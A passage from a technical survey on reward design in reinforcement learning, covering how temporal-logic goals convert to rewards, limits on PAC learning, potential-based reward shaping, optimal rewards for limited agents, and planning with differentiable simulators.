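Suppose a traveller at a fork wants to reach a goal eventually, and the choice of route is final. The road reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a permanent breakdown. The path reaches the goal with probability q at each step and never breaks down. The probability V that the path eventually reaches the goal satisfies V = q + (1 − q)V, so V = 1 for any q above zero. If q = 0, every V satisfies the equation, and the correct value is the smallest solution, 0. The path is therefore the better choice for any positive q, however small, and the road is better when q is zero.

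Synthesis can require a lot of computation, since the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) deals with agents that see only part of the state. Finding the highest achievable probability is then undecidable even with a complete model, so the paper's method searches for policies whose success can be verified.

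### Discounted rewards and the road-and-path problem

Now suppose the designer doesn't know q and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, with discount factor γ. The road is worth 0.9, and the path is worth

$$q + \gamma(1-q)\,q + \gamma^2(1-q)^2 q + \dots = \frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

With q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the path is worth about 0.50, so the agent takes the road even though the path is certain to lead to the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the path worth about 0.91, and the agent correctly takes it. But if q were 0.001, the path would again be worth only about 0.50 with the same γ. The agent prefers the path only if 1 − γ is smaller than q/(9(1 − q)), which is roughly q/9 for small q. No fixed discount factor works for every q, so the designer has to know something about q to choose a suitable one.

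Other rewards fail in other ways. For example, with a penalty of 10 for a breakdown, the road is worth −0.1, so the agent takes the path for every q, even when q = 0 and the road is the only way to the goal.

Alur and colleagues call a conversion from a goal to a reward *optimality-preserving* if, for every transition function, each policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the goal. They prove in Theorem 1 that no conversion to a reward machine with discounted rewards is optimality-preserving for "eventually reach b". In the example, the reward must make the road strictly better than the path when q = 0. If q is then raised very slightly, the first few thousand steps on the path are almost always the same as before, and discounting makes later rewards nearly worthless. The path's value therefore barely changes, and the reward still favors the road even though the path is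 now better for the goal. The argument works for any reward that depends on the history, even with unlimited memory, and a small change to the proof covers safety goals such as "never enter the fire".

Practical methods usually have a parameter that the user must set. In a method by Hahn and colleagues (2019), described by Alur and colleagues, each visit to an accepting state ends the run in success with a small probability 1 − λ. Suppose the goal is to visit a depot infinitely often, and one route passes the depot 100 times before leaving it forever. With λ = 0.99, that route counts as a success 63% of the time, so a learner would prefer it to a route that satisfies the goal half the time. With λ = 0.999, it counts as a success only about 10% of the time. A large enough λ always works, but how large depends on the transition probabilities, and in practice users choose a high default. *Learning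 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar method in which the discount factor depends on assumptions about the unknown environment. Alur and colleagues note that such algorithms have worked well in experiments, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

### Long-run average rewards

The problem in the example arises because late arrivals get little weight. A *limit-average* reward fixes this by scoring a run on its long-run average reward per step, which no finite delay can change. If the agent receives 0 until it arrives and 1 at every step afterwards, the road has an expected average of 0.9. The path has an average of 1 for every positive q and 0 for q = 0. Alur and colleagues show that a machine of this kind preserves optimality for all reachability goals, and that swapping the 0s and 1s does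 the same for safety goals.

Goals that require something to happen infinitely often are harder to turn into rewards. Suppose one delivery route visits the depot at every step but has a 1% chance of failing at the outset, while another visits it only once every million steps but never fails. The slow route is better for the goal "visit the depot infinitely often", but rewarding each visit favours the fast one. A machine with more memory can allow for longer gaps between visits, but because its memory is finite, some gaps will always be too long. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine can overcome this problem if its only input is the labels in the formula, which here record whether the agent is at the depot. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

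Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answered that question in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. They first show that the reward needs memory, even when the designer knows every probability. A car can wait where it is or drive to a petrol station and back, and its goal is to visit the station exactly once. Under a memoryless reward, a car that visits once and then waits forever gets the same long-run average as a car that only waits, because a single trip has no effect on an infinite average. So whenever the first car's behaviour is optimal, the second's is too. A reward machine solves the problem with three memory states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state.

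### A reward machine for any temporal goal

Le and colleagues build their general machine in two stages. In the first, the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities but can find the accepting end components just from knowing which transitions are possible.

The machine designates one action for each state in an accepting end component, so that an agent following the designated actions satisfies the goal. It gives a reward of 1 per step inside the component, and nothing more once the agent departs from a designated action. Suppose an agent can wait in a yard or drive to the depot and back, and should visit the depot infinitely often. The yard and the depot together form an accepting end component. If every step inside it were rewarded, the agent could earn full reward by waiting in the yard forever. The machine prevents this by designating driving in both states.

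With this machine, a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the goal. For every policy, some policy also earns an average reward at least as high as the first policy's probability of satisfying the goal. A policy that maximizes average reward therefore also maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal, whatever the sizes of the transition probabilities. The machine needs only about as many memory states as the automaton for the goal.

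In the second stage, the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, so the machine records every transition the agent has made. It works out components and designated actions from this record and rewards the agent based on them. If the agent departs from a designated action, the reward stops until the agent discovers a new transition. An apparent component may have an exit that the agent hasn't seen yet. But an agent that keeps repeating the same actions will, with probability 1, eventually see all their possible outcomes, so if it receives full reward forever, the component must be real.

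This construction preserves optimality for every LTL and ω-regular goal. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of satisfying the goal. However, the construction can require a huge number of memory states, because each set of transitions the agent might record is a separate state. With ten product states and two actions, there are 200 conceivable transitions and more than 10⁶⁰ possible sets of them.

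### Learning in the limit

A correct reward is of little use unless a learner can optimise it. Alur and colleagues had also asked whether any algorithm learns LTL goals *in the limit*, meaning that its policies approach the best possible success probability as experience accumulates. Le and colleagues gave one. In round k, it solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, failing with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is high enough, every successful round returns a policy that is optimal for the long-run average reward.

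In the road-and-path example with q = 0.01, the learner selects the path in every successful round from round 892 onwards. With q = 0.001, this begins at round 8,992. Since q is unknown, the learner can't determine whether it has reached the round after which its answers are right. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) also pursues optimality in the limit, for goals that require reaching a target.

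### No fixed number of samples is enough

A user would usually prefer a PAC guarantee, under which the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples fixed in advance. That number may depend on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with such guarantees exist for ordinary discounted rewards.

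No such guarantee is possible for the traveller. Suppose a learner has taken a million steps on the path without arriving. This is certain to happen if q = 0, but it also happens 99% of the time if q is one in a hundred million, so the learner can hardly ever tell which case it is in. A policy that takes the path with probability x falls short of the best policy by 0.9x in the first case and 0.1(1 − x) in the second. For every x, at least one of these losses is 0.09 or more, so no policy is within 0.05 of the best in both cases. More samples don't solve the problem, because q could be even smaller.

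Yang and colleagues use a more severe pair of environments. Each has two buttons that usually do nothing. In one environment, button 1 leads to the goal with probability p per press and button 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that is nearly perfect in one is nearly useless in the other. The number of samples N needed for a guarantee in both satisfies

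$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million.

They prove that an LTL goal has a PAC guarantee exactly when it is *finitary*, which means that you can always tell whether a run satisfies it after some fixed number of steps. "Stay safe for two steps" is finitary, while "always stay safe" is not, because a run that has been safe so far can still fail later. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety goals and say that their proof extends to reachability.

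The theorem also covers simulators that can be queried, because no fixed number of queries can distinguish an impossible transition from an extremely rare one. A designer who can read the code can tell them apart by checking whether q is exactly zero. For these goals, the important difference is therefore whether the designer can read the dynamics or only sample them.

Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms for this weakness on the button environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. They measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. The success rate eventually reached nearly 1 for each p, but the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p therefore can't tell how much progress the learner has made.

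Planning with estimated probabilities has the same weakness. If q is really 0 but is estimated as 0.0001, the synthesized policy takes the path, and the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0. Under discounted rewards, such small errors cause only small losses. Alur and colleagues use this difference to show that a broad class of conversions from safety goals to discounted rewards, including ones that modify the environment, cannot guarantee that near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the goal.

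### Guarantees from extra knowledge

A little knowledge of the environment can restore the guarantee. Suppose the learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. If the path can reach the goal, the chance of walking 3,000 steps without arriving is at most about 5%, so a learner that hasn't arrived by then can be fairly confident that q = 0. If the learner instead has a list of possible transitions, and one leads from the path to the goal, it can choose the path without trying it first.

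*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a bound on how long the environment takes to show its long-term behaviour. Under any fixed policy, a run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. The policy's *ε-recurrence time* T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a group twice. The environment's T is the largest value over all policies that choose one fixed action per state.

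On the path with q = 0.01, T is about 300 steps for ε = 0.05. With q = 0, T is tiny because the traveller is already where it will stay. From a bound of 300 on T, the learner can therefore infer that q is either zero or at least about 0.01, which excludes the very small positive values that make the problem impossible.

The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and treats every action it has not tried often enough as a sure way to satisfy the goal, which leads it to explore. It repeatedly computes the best policy for its current model, follows that policy for T steps and updates the model, until the policy can reach only well-tested parts of the environment within T steps. The number of samples needed grows at most polynomially in T, the numbers of states and actions, and 1/ε.

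The guarantee can still be very conservative. In a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two squares, the product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair before the algorithm treats the pair as known. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and Perez and colleagues saw no run return a suboptimal policy. They suggest that far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

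They also show how to bound T using the smallest positive transition probability, but that bound is much looser. In the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. Knowing the recurrence time directly is therefore far more useful, but Yang and colleagues point out that such time horizons are generally unknown.

Recent work looks for other quantities and restrictions that make learning possible:

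- *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. For the path, this is 1/q.
- *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers environments without maximal end components, regions where an agent could remain forever. A path with q = 0 would be such a region, so this restriction rules it out.
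- *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample bounds with a queryable simulator for goals of returning to certain states under a constraint. It leaves ω-regular goals to future work.

A designer may instead know a range for each probability and want the best result in the worst case. If q lies between 0.001 and 0.02, the path is certain to arrive, so it is the right choice. If the range is 0 to 0.02, the path never arrives in the worst case, so the road is better. Earlier work on temporal goals avoided this jump by assuming that the set of possible transitions stays fixed. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) computes exact worst-case values for ω-regular goals, which that earlier work approximated.

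### Guarantees from a different goal

A designer can also obtain a guarantee by choosing a goal whose success or failure can be determined in a finite run, such as arriving by a deadline. If q = 0.01 and the traveller must arrive within 100 steps, the path succeeds 63% of the time and the road is better. The path is better when the deadline is 230 steps or more. The designer can set the deadline without knowing q, based on how late arrival would still be useful, and PAC algorithms for finite horizons then apply.

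LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite runs, suits goals of this kind but loses some distinctions, since "infinitely often a" and "eventually always a" both come to mean that a is true at the last step. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version in which statements have truth values between 0 and 1. For "eventually near the goal", the monitor stores the highest nearness value so far and bases the reward on it, so the agent gets feedback before it fully succeeds. In the paper's experiments, these monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and better in some environments.

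Designers who have no deadline but prefer early success can build discounting into the logic itself. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a logic in which "eventually a" is worth λⁿ if a first becomes true at step n, and "always a" is worth 1 − λⁿ if a first fails at step n. With λ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the road is then the right choice for the traveller, because the goal now includes arriving soon.

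Discounting can also change a formula's meaning in less obvious ways. "Always a, and eventually not a" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, the value of an "and" formula is the lower of its two parts' values. With λ = 0.99, the best policy therefore keeps a true for 69 steps and then makes it false, for a score of about 0.5. A designer who switches to discounted LTL to gain a guarantee should check that the new formula still describes the intended task.

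The paper compares what is possible for each kind of goal:

| Goal | Memory needed by an optimal policy | Computing an optimal policy with known probabilities | PAC learning with unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machine | finite | possible | possible |
| LTL | finite | possible | impossible without extra knowledge |
| Discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | possible | possible |
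| Discounted LTL, several discount factors | can be infinite | open | possible |

In the last row, learning seems easier than computing with full knowledge because the two columns use different standards. A learner needs only a nearly optimal policy and can ignore the distant future, while the open problem is to find an exactly optimal one.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general test for whether such goals can be learned with a PAC guarantee. A goal passes if, for any tolerance, two runs that agree for enough steps always have scores within that tolerance. For discounted rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99, 917 steps are enough for a tolerance of 0.01. "Eventually reach the goal" fails because two runs can agree for any number of steps before one reaches the goal and the other never does. Discounted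 reward machines pass, as does geometric LTL, which gives each time operator a random deadline. The test is sufficient but not necessary for a PAC guarantee. It also applies only to the goal as written, so a discounted reward for the traveller passes even though the policy learned from it may be the wrong one for eventual arrival.

Some recent methods offer a guarantee only when a requirement can be satisfied with probability 1. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use a logic for measured quantities and real time, which can express requirements such as "the temperature drops below 50 degrees within ten seconds". Their reward machines include clocks in their memory and do not require a model of the dynamics. In simulations, agents trained with these machines learned faster and satisfied long-horizon requirements more often than agents trained with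 earlier methods. Any policy that earns the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the requirement with probability 1. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the guarantee does not apply, and the designer has to measure how often the trained agent succeeds.

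## How much guidance the reward must give to learners and planners

A reward can describe a task correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent in a corridor can step forward, step back or wait, and receives 1 on entering the goal and 0 at every other step. A learner that has seen only zeros has no reason to step forward instead of back, which is why designers use reward shaping. The learner's access to the dynamics affects how much shaping it needs, and the designer's knowledge of the dynamics affects how safely shaping can be added.

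### When a bonus for progress backfires

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the designer adds a bonus b for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, including the last one. An agent next to the goal can enter it and collect 1 + b. It can also step back and forth forever, collecting b every second step, which is worth 0.9b/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74b. If b is larger than about 0.27, the agent earns a higher discounted return by stepping back and forth than by entering the goal.

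In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

A designer with the transition table can calculate the limit of 0.27 and choose a bonus of 0.2. But the limit depends on the dynamics. If the door to the goal sticks and opens on only one try in ten, trying to enter is worth 0.53(1 + b), and the limit drops to 0.125. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent now paces forever. The more the door sticks, the lower the limit, so a designer who knows nothing about the door cannot be certain that any positive bonus is safe.

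### Potential-based shaping

An obvious repair is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell found the exact form in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The reward for each transition from s to s′ then gains the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of h steps, the potential of each state in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The discounted sum of the added terms is

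$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^h\,\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as h grows. Shaping therefore adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds for any dynamics.

In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, and let the agent start at distance 3. A step forward earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and a step back costs 0.6. Waiting earns 0.3 each time, which looks like an invitation to do nothing. The totals show that it is harmless:

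| Behaviour from distance 3 | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | 3 | 3.81 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Step back and forth forever | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The Bellman equation leads to the same conclusion. Let Q*(s,a) be the optimal action value that Q-learning estimates. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of its equation, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

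$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\, r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the new optimal values are the old ones minus Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short under the original one.

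The argument can fail where an episode ends, because no later step subtracts the last potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Suppose a pit beside the starting point ends the episode, and the designer gives it a potential of 2. Jumping in earns 0.9 × 2 + 3 = 4.8, more than the 3.81 for reaching the goal. With a potential of zero, the jump earns only 3, so the agent walks to the goal instead. A time limit that cuts episodes short can cause the same problem.

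### What a designer can check in advance

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy for some choice of dynamics and task reward.

The proof starts from the fact that if the added reward is not potential-based, some pair of routes from the same state must have different totals of it, say 3 and 1. Suppose the agent can choose either route, and the task reward is 1 higher for the second. The second route is the right one, but the first has the higher sum of task reward and added reward, so an agent trained on that sum takes the wrong route.

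The original proof assumed that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened it to cover designers who know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches. For example, knowing that an environment is a grid without teleportation doesn't give the designer any other safe option. In the sticking door example, the designer likewise knows the whole map of the corridor and lacks only one probability.

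Bahrpeyma warns that the converse only rules out a guarantee across all dynamics. Additions to the reward that are not potential-based can still preserve the optimal policies in a particular environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes explicit that the full set of changes that preserve them depends on the transition function.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one such change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same. In the environment with hard ground and sand, moving off the hard ground succeeds 80% of the time. A designer could add 1 to the reward for each success and subtract 4 for each failure, which would change the average reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. But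 if the true chance of success were 75%, the change would lower the reward by an average of 0.25 per attempt, and the agent might stop trying to reach the food.

When the dynamics are hidden, potential-based terms are the only additions to the reward that a designer can know are safe before training. A designer with the full transition table can also check other bonuses one at a time, while one with only a simulator can check them approximately from samples.

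### Choosing a potential

Potential-based reward shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, how quickly a learner finds that policy depends on the choice of potential.

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the corridor, a state at distance d has the value 0.9^(d−1), so the values at distances 1 to 4 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A step forward from distance 3 then scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Entering the goal also scores 0, because the reward of 1 cancels the potential of the last square. A step back from distance 3 scores 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154, and waiting there scores −0.081. Because every correct step scores 0 and every mistake scores below 0, a learner needs to look only one step ahead.

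Anyone who can compute these values has already solved the task, so in practice designers use rough estimates. Klassen describes an example from the 1999 paper, a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining, which is the number of squares to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half that potential, and learning was faster with either one than with none.

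In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a guess at the steps needed to reach the goal directly. This potential ignores where the agent is between flags, but it rises when the agent collects the next one, which signals progress to the learner.

For learners that store their values in a table, a designer can give the same help without changing the reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. The two make the same updates throughout learning. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as most simple learners do.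 The potential therefore works as an initial guess that experience gradually corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also affects others.

Results on complex robots are more modest. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with the ordinary added rewards that most robotics researchers use. On a simulated humanoid, potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended much less on the size of the added terms, so those terms were easier to tune.

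#### Potentials that change during training

A learner's own value estimates are a natural source of potentials because they improve with experience. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential terms still cancel when the potential changes over time, if each transition uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters.

Many modern learners store transitions and reuse them later, which makes it harder to shape rewards correctly with a potential that changes during learning. Bahrpeyma explains that the shaping terms fail to cancel if a program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored transition but keeps the old potential for the departure state. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the form of ordinary shaping, although the reward then changes slightly after each update.

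Other extensions have turned out to be unsafe. A 2015 method was meant to convert any reward into a potential that depends on the state, action and time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the added reward during training until it disappears.

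The potential can also depend on what the agent has learned. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell treat every added reward, including bonuses for novelty, as shaping in a larger problem whose states include the agent's knowledge. A state's value then has one part for the information gathered and another for the agent's physical situation. Their theory predicts when a bonus will lead to useless behaviour, such as watching random noise on a television.

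#### Progress on a formal task

*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) shows that rewarding progress can also go wrong when goals are written in temporal logic, even though these goals seem to come with a ready-made measure of progress. That measure comes from an automaton that records how much of the task remains. In the paper's example, an agent has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order while avoiding a yellow one. Each required flag brings the agent one unit closer to completion, and the discount factor is 0.9.

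| Policy | Outcome | Reward for progress | With a penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | fails | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue after 20 | succeeds | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | fails | 0 | −0.69 |

The best of the three policies under the progress reward collects the nearer flag and never finishes, while the best one under the penalty walks straight into the yellow flag to end the episode.

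A potential-based version would avoid both errors. Suppose the task reward is 1 for completion and the potential is zero whenever the episode ends. Then only the successful policy earns task reward, about 0.14, and the shaping shifts all three policies' returns equally.

Kwon and colleagues instead adjust the rewards during training. When the success rate stays too low, their method increases the measured distance to completion for the states where the agent gets stuck. In their example, one update raises the reward for the final flag from 1 to 101. The successful policy is then worth about 13.9, compared with 0.39 for the policy that stops halfway. On their benchmarks, agents generally learned faster with this method than with the alternatives tested, including methods that combined reward machines with potential-based shaping.

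### Better rewards for limited agents

Potential-based shaping preserves the behaviour of an agent that eventually finds the optimal policy. Many agents never do, because they plan only a few steps ahead or cannot observe everything that matters. For them, a reward that changes the optimal policy may produce better results.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues formalized this problem. They defined the *optimal reward* as the training reward that leads a particular agent in a particular environment to the highest expected task score. Training on the optimal reward does at least as well as training on the task score, since the designer could always choose the task score as the reward, and whether it does better depends on the agent's limits.

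Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea with a simulated bird that eats worms. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of a different corridor. The task score is the average number of worms eaten per step.

The bird estimates the transition probabilities from experience and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From some positions the worm is eight steps away, counting the step for eating it. A bird that plans only five steps ahead finds no reward in any plan from those positions, so it moves at random. The alternative training reward combines a reward for eating with one for actions that the bird has not taken recently in the same place. If the bird last took an action in that place c steps ago, the extra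 reward for taking it again is proportional to 1 − 1/c. This leads the bird to search the corridors systematically.

The researchers searched for the best weights separately for each planning depth. The extra reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird does not plan, or at depth 8 and above, where it can already plan a path to any worm. It helped considerably at the depths in between. In some cases, a bird with the best reward did as well as one that planned two steps further with the original reward.

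In the next experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. It treated what it saw as the complete state, so its model of the environment was wrong.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Planner trained on the task score | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Planner with the best training reward | 0.0745 |
| Planner that remembers where it has searched | 0.1153 |

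When the bird planned for worms with the wrong model, it did about 700 times worse than when it moved at random. With the best training reward, it achieved 65% of the result of the agent without this limit. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something new, so an agent maximises it mostly by wandering about. An agent that could remember where it had searched would probably eat fewer worms if it pursued this reward instead of the task score.

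The method is also practical only with a fast simulator, because Sorg and colleagues found the weights by simulating whole lifetimes of 10,000 steps for many candidate rewards. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed an alternative that adjusts the reward during a single lifetime, using the agent's experience to estimate which changes would improve the task score.

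### What planners need from a reward

Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulators, offers little more than black-box access. *Robotic Manipulation* (Tedrake, 2020) contrasts it with Drake, a robotics toolbox designed to expose the equations so that algorithms can use their structure. One exercise in these course notes uses a policy trained through Gymnasium to flip a box in two dimensions with a single point-like finger. Training ran for three million steps, even though the reward gave feedback at every step.

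A much sparser reward can be enough when the learner has more access to the dynamics. In the earlier task of twenty correct choices in a row, random attempts need about a million episodes to find the reward. If the outcomes are deterministic and the learner can query a simulator in any of the twenty states, it can learn what every action does with forty queries. Value iteration then propagates the final reward back to the start in twenty sweeps, with no shaping.

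Most planners cannot cover the whole environment in this way. *Model-predictive control* (MPC), a standard method in robotics and industrial control, uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action and then plans again. Because MPC optimises the written reward directly, a designer can change the reward and see different behaviour at the next step, without retraining. But if the controller plans five steps ahead and the goal is eight steps away, a reward given only for reaching the goal scores every plan zero.

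Potential-based shaping solves this problem. Over a five-step plan, it adds γ⁵Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every plan, so shaping in effect scores each plan by its final state. If the potential is the negative distance to the goal, the controller in the corridor walks towards the goal.

The guarantee about optimal policies assumes an agent that takes the whole future into account, so it does not apply here. A poor potential can therefore do lasting harm. Suppose a wall blocks the direct route, and the way around it begins with ten steps that lead away from the goal. If the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, a controller that plans five steps ahead will stay at the wall forever.

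Game-playing programs learn this end-of-plan score instead of using one written by a designer. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2018, receives only the rules and a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Before each move during training, it examines about 800 positions in a growing tree of possible continuations. A neural network trained on the results of finished games estimates the value of the position at the end of each branch. The estimate has the same role in the search as a potential, and it improves as the program plays.

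AlphaZero's sparse reward works partly because every game ends with a result and the program, by playing itself, always faces an opponent of equal strength, so it sees both wins and losses from early on. Even so, it played 44 million training games of chess. In the task with twenty choices, a search of 800 positions would almost never find the reward, and an untrained network would have nothing to learn from. Knowing the rules therefore reduces the need for guidance but does not always remove it.

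A planner can also learn its model. MuZero (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2020) searches using a learned network instead of the game's rules. The network predicts only what the search uses, which is rewards, values and likely good moves, and is not trained to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of Atari games. It still learns from a real game that enforces the rules and returns the result, so that experience must contain enough reward to train its predictions.

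### Differentiable simulators

Some simulators calculate how the next state would change if the action changed slightly. A program can use the chain rule to combine these derivatives over a whole run and compute how to adjust every action to increase the reward. A learner with black-box access has to estimate these adjustments by trying many variations.

A learner that uses derivatives of the dynamics needs a reward whose slope shows it how to improve. A reward of 1 for reaching a target has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, because moving the final position by a millimetre usually doesn't change the reward. Designers therefore use smooth rewards, such as minus the squared distance to the target. A gradient-based learner may need a more detailed reward than a planner that is given only a bare success signal, even though the learner has more information about the dynamics.

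A smooth reward is not enough if the dynamics have jumps, which physical contact often causes. Suppose a robot throws a ball at a wall, and the ball clears it if its speed is above 5 metres per second. The robot aims for exactly 5, with random variation of 0.5, and receives 1 if the ball lands on the far side. Aiming slightly faster would raise the chance of success by about 0.8 per extra metre per second. But a tiny change in speed doesn't change the result of any single simulated throw, so the derivative computed through the simulator is zero, even when averaged over a million throws.

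Many simulators replace the jump with a steep but continuous slope. If the result rises from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.001 metres per second, the derivative is 1,000 inside that range and zero outside it. The average derivative is now correct in principle, but only about one throw in 1,250 falls within the range. The average over a batch of 100 throws is therefore zero 92% of the time and at least 10 otherwise.

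Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues analysed both problems in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). They found that the simulator's exact derivatives can give a worse gradient estimate than comparing the rewards of random variations, which is all a black-box learner can do. They propose combining the two estimates, using the derivatives where they agree with the sampled rewards and the samples elsewhere.

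Other researchers have limited the damage by differentiating through only short stretches of a run. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues use a learned value function to estimate the reward after each stretch. This cut training time on a simulated muscle-driven humanoid by a factor of more than 17 compared with the best established method. In *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024), Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues shorten the stretches where contacts make the derivatives unreliable. Their agents earned 40% more reward on a set of walking and running tasks than agents trained without derivatives.

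### Learning about many situations from one experience

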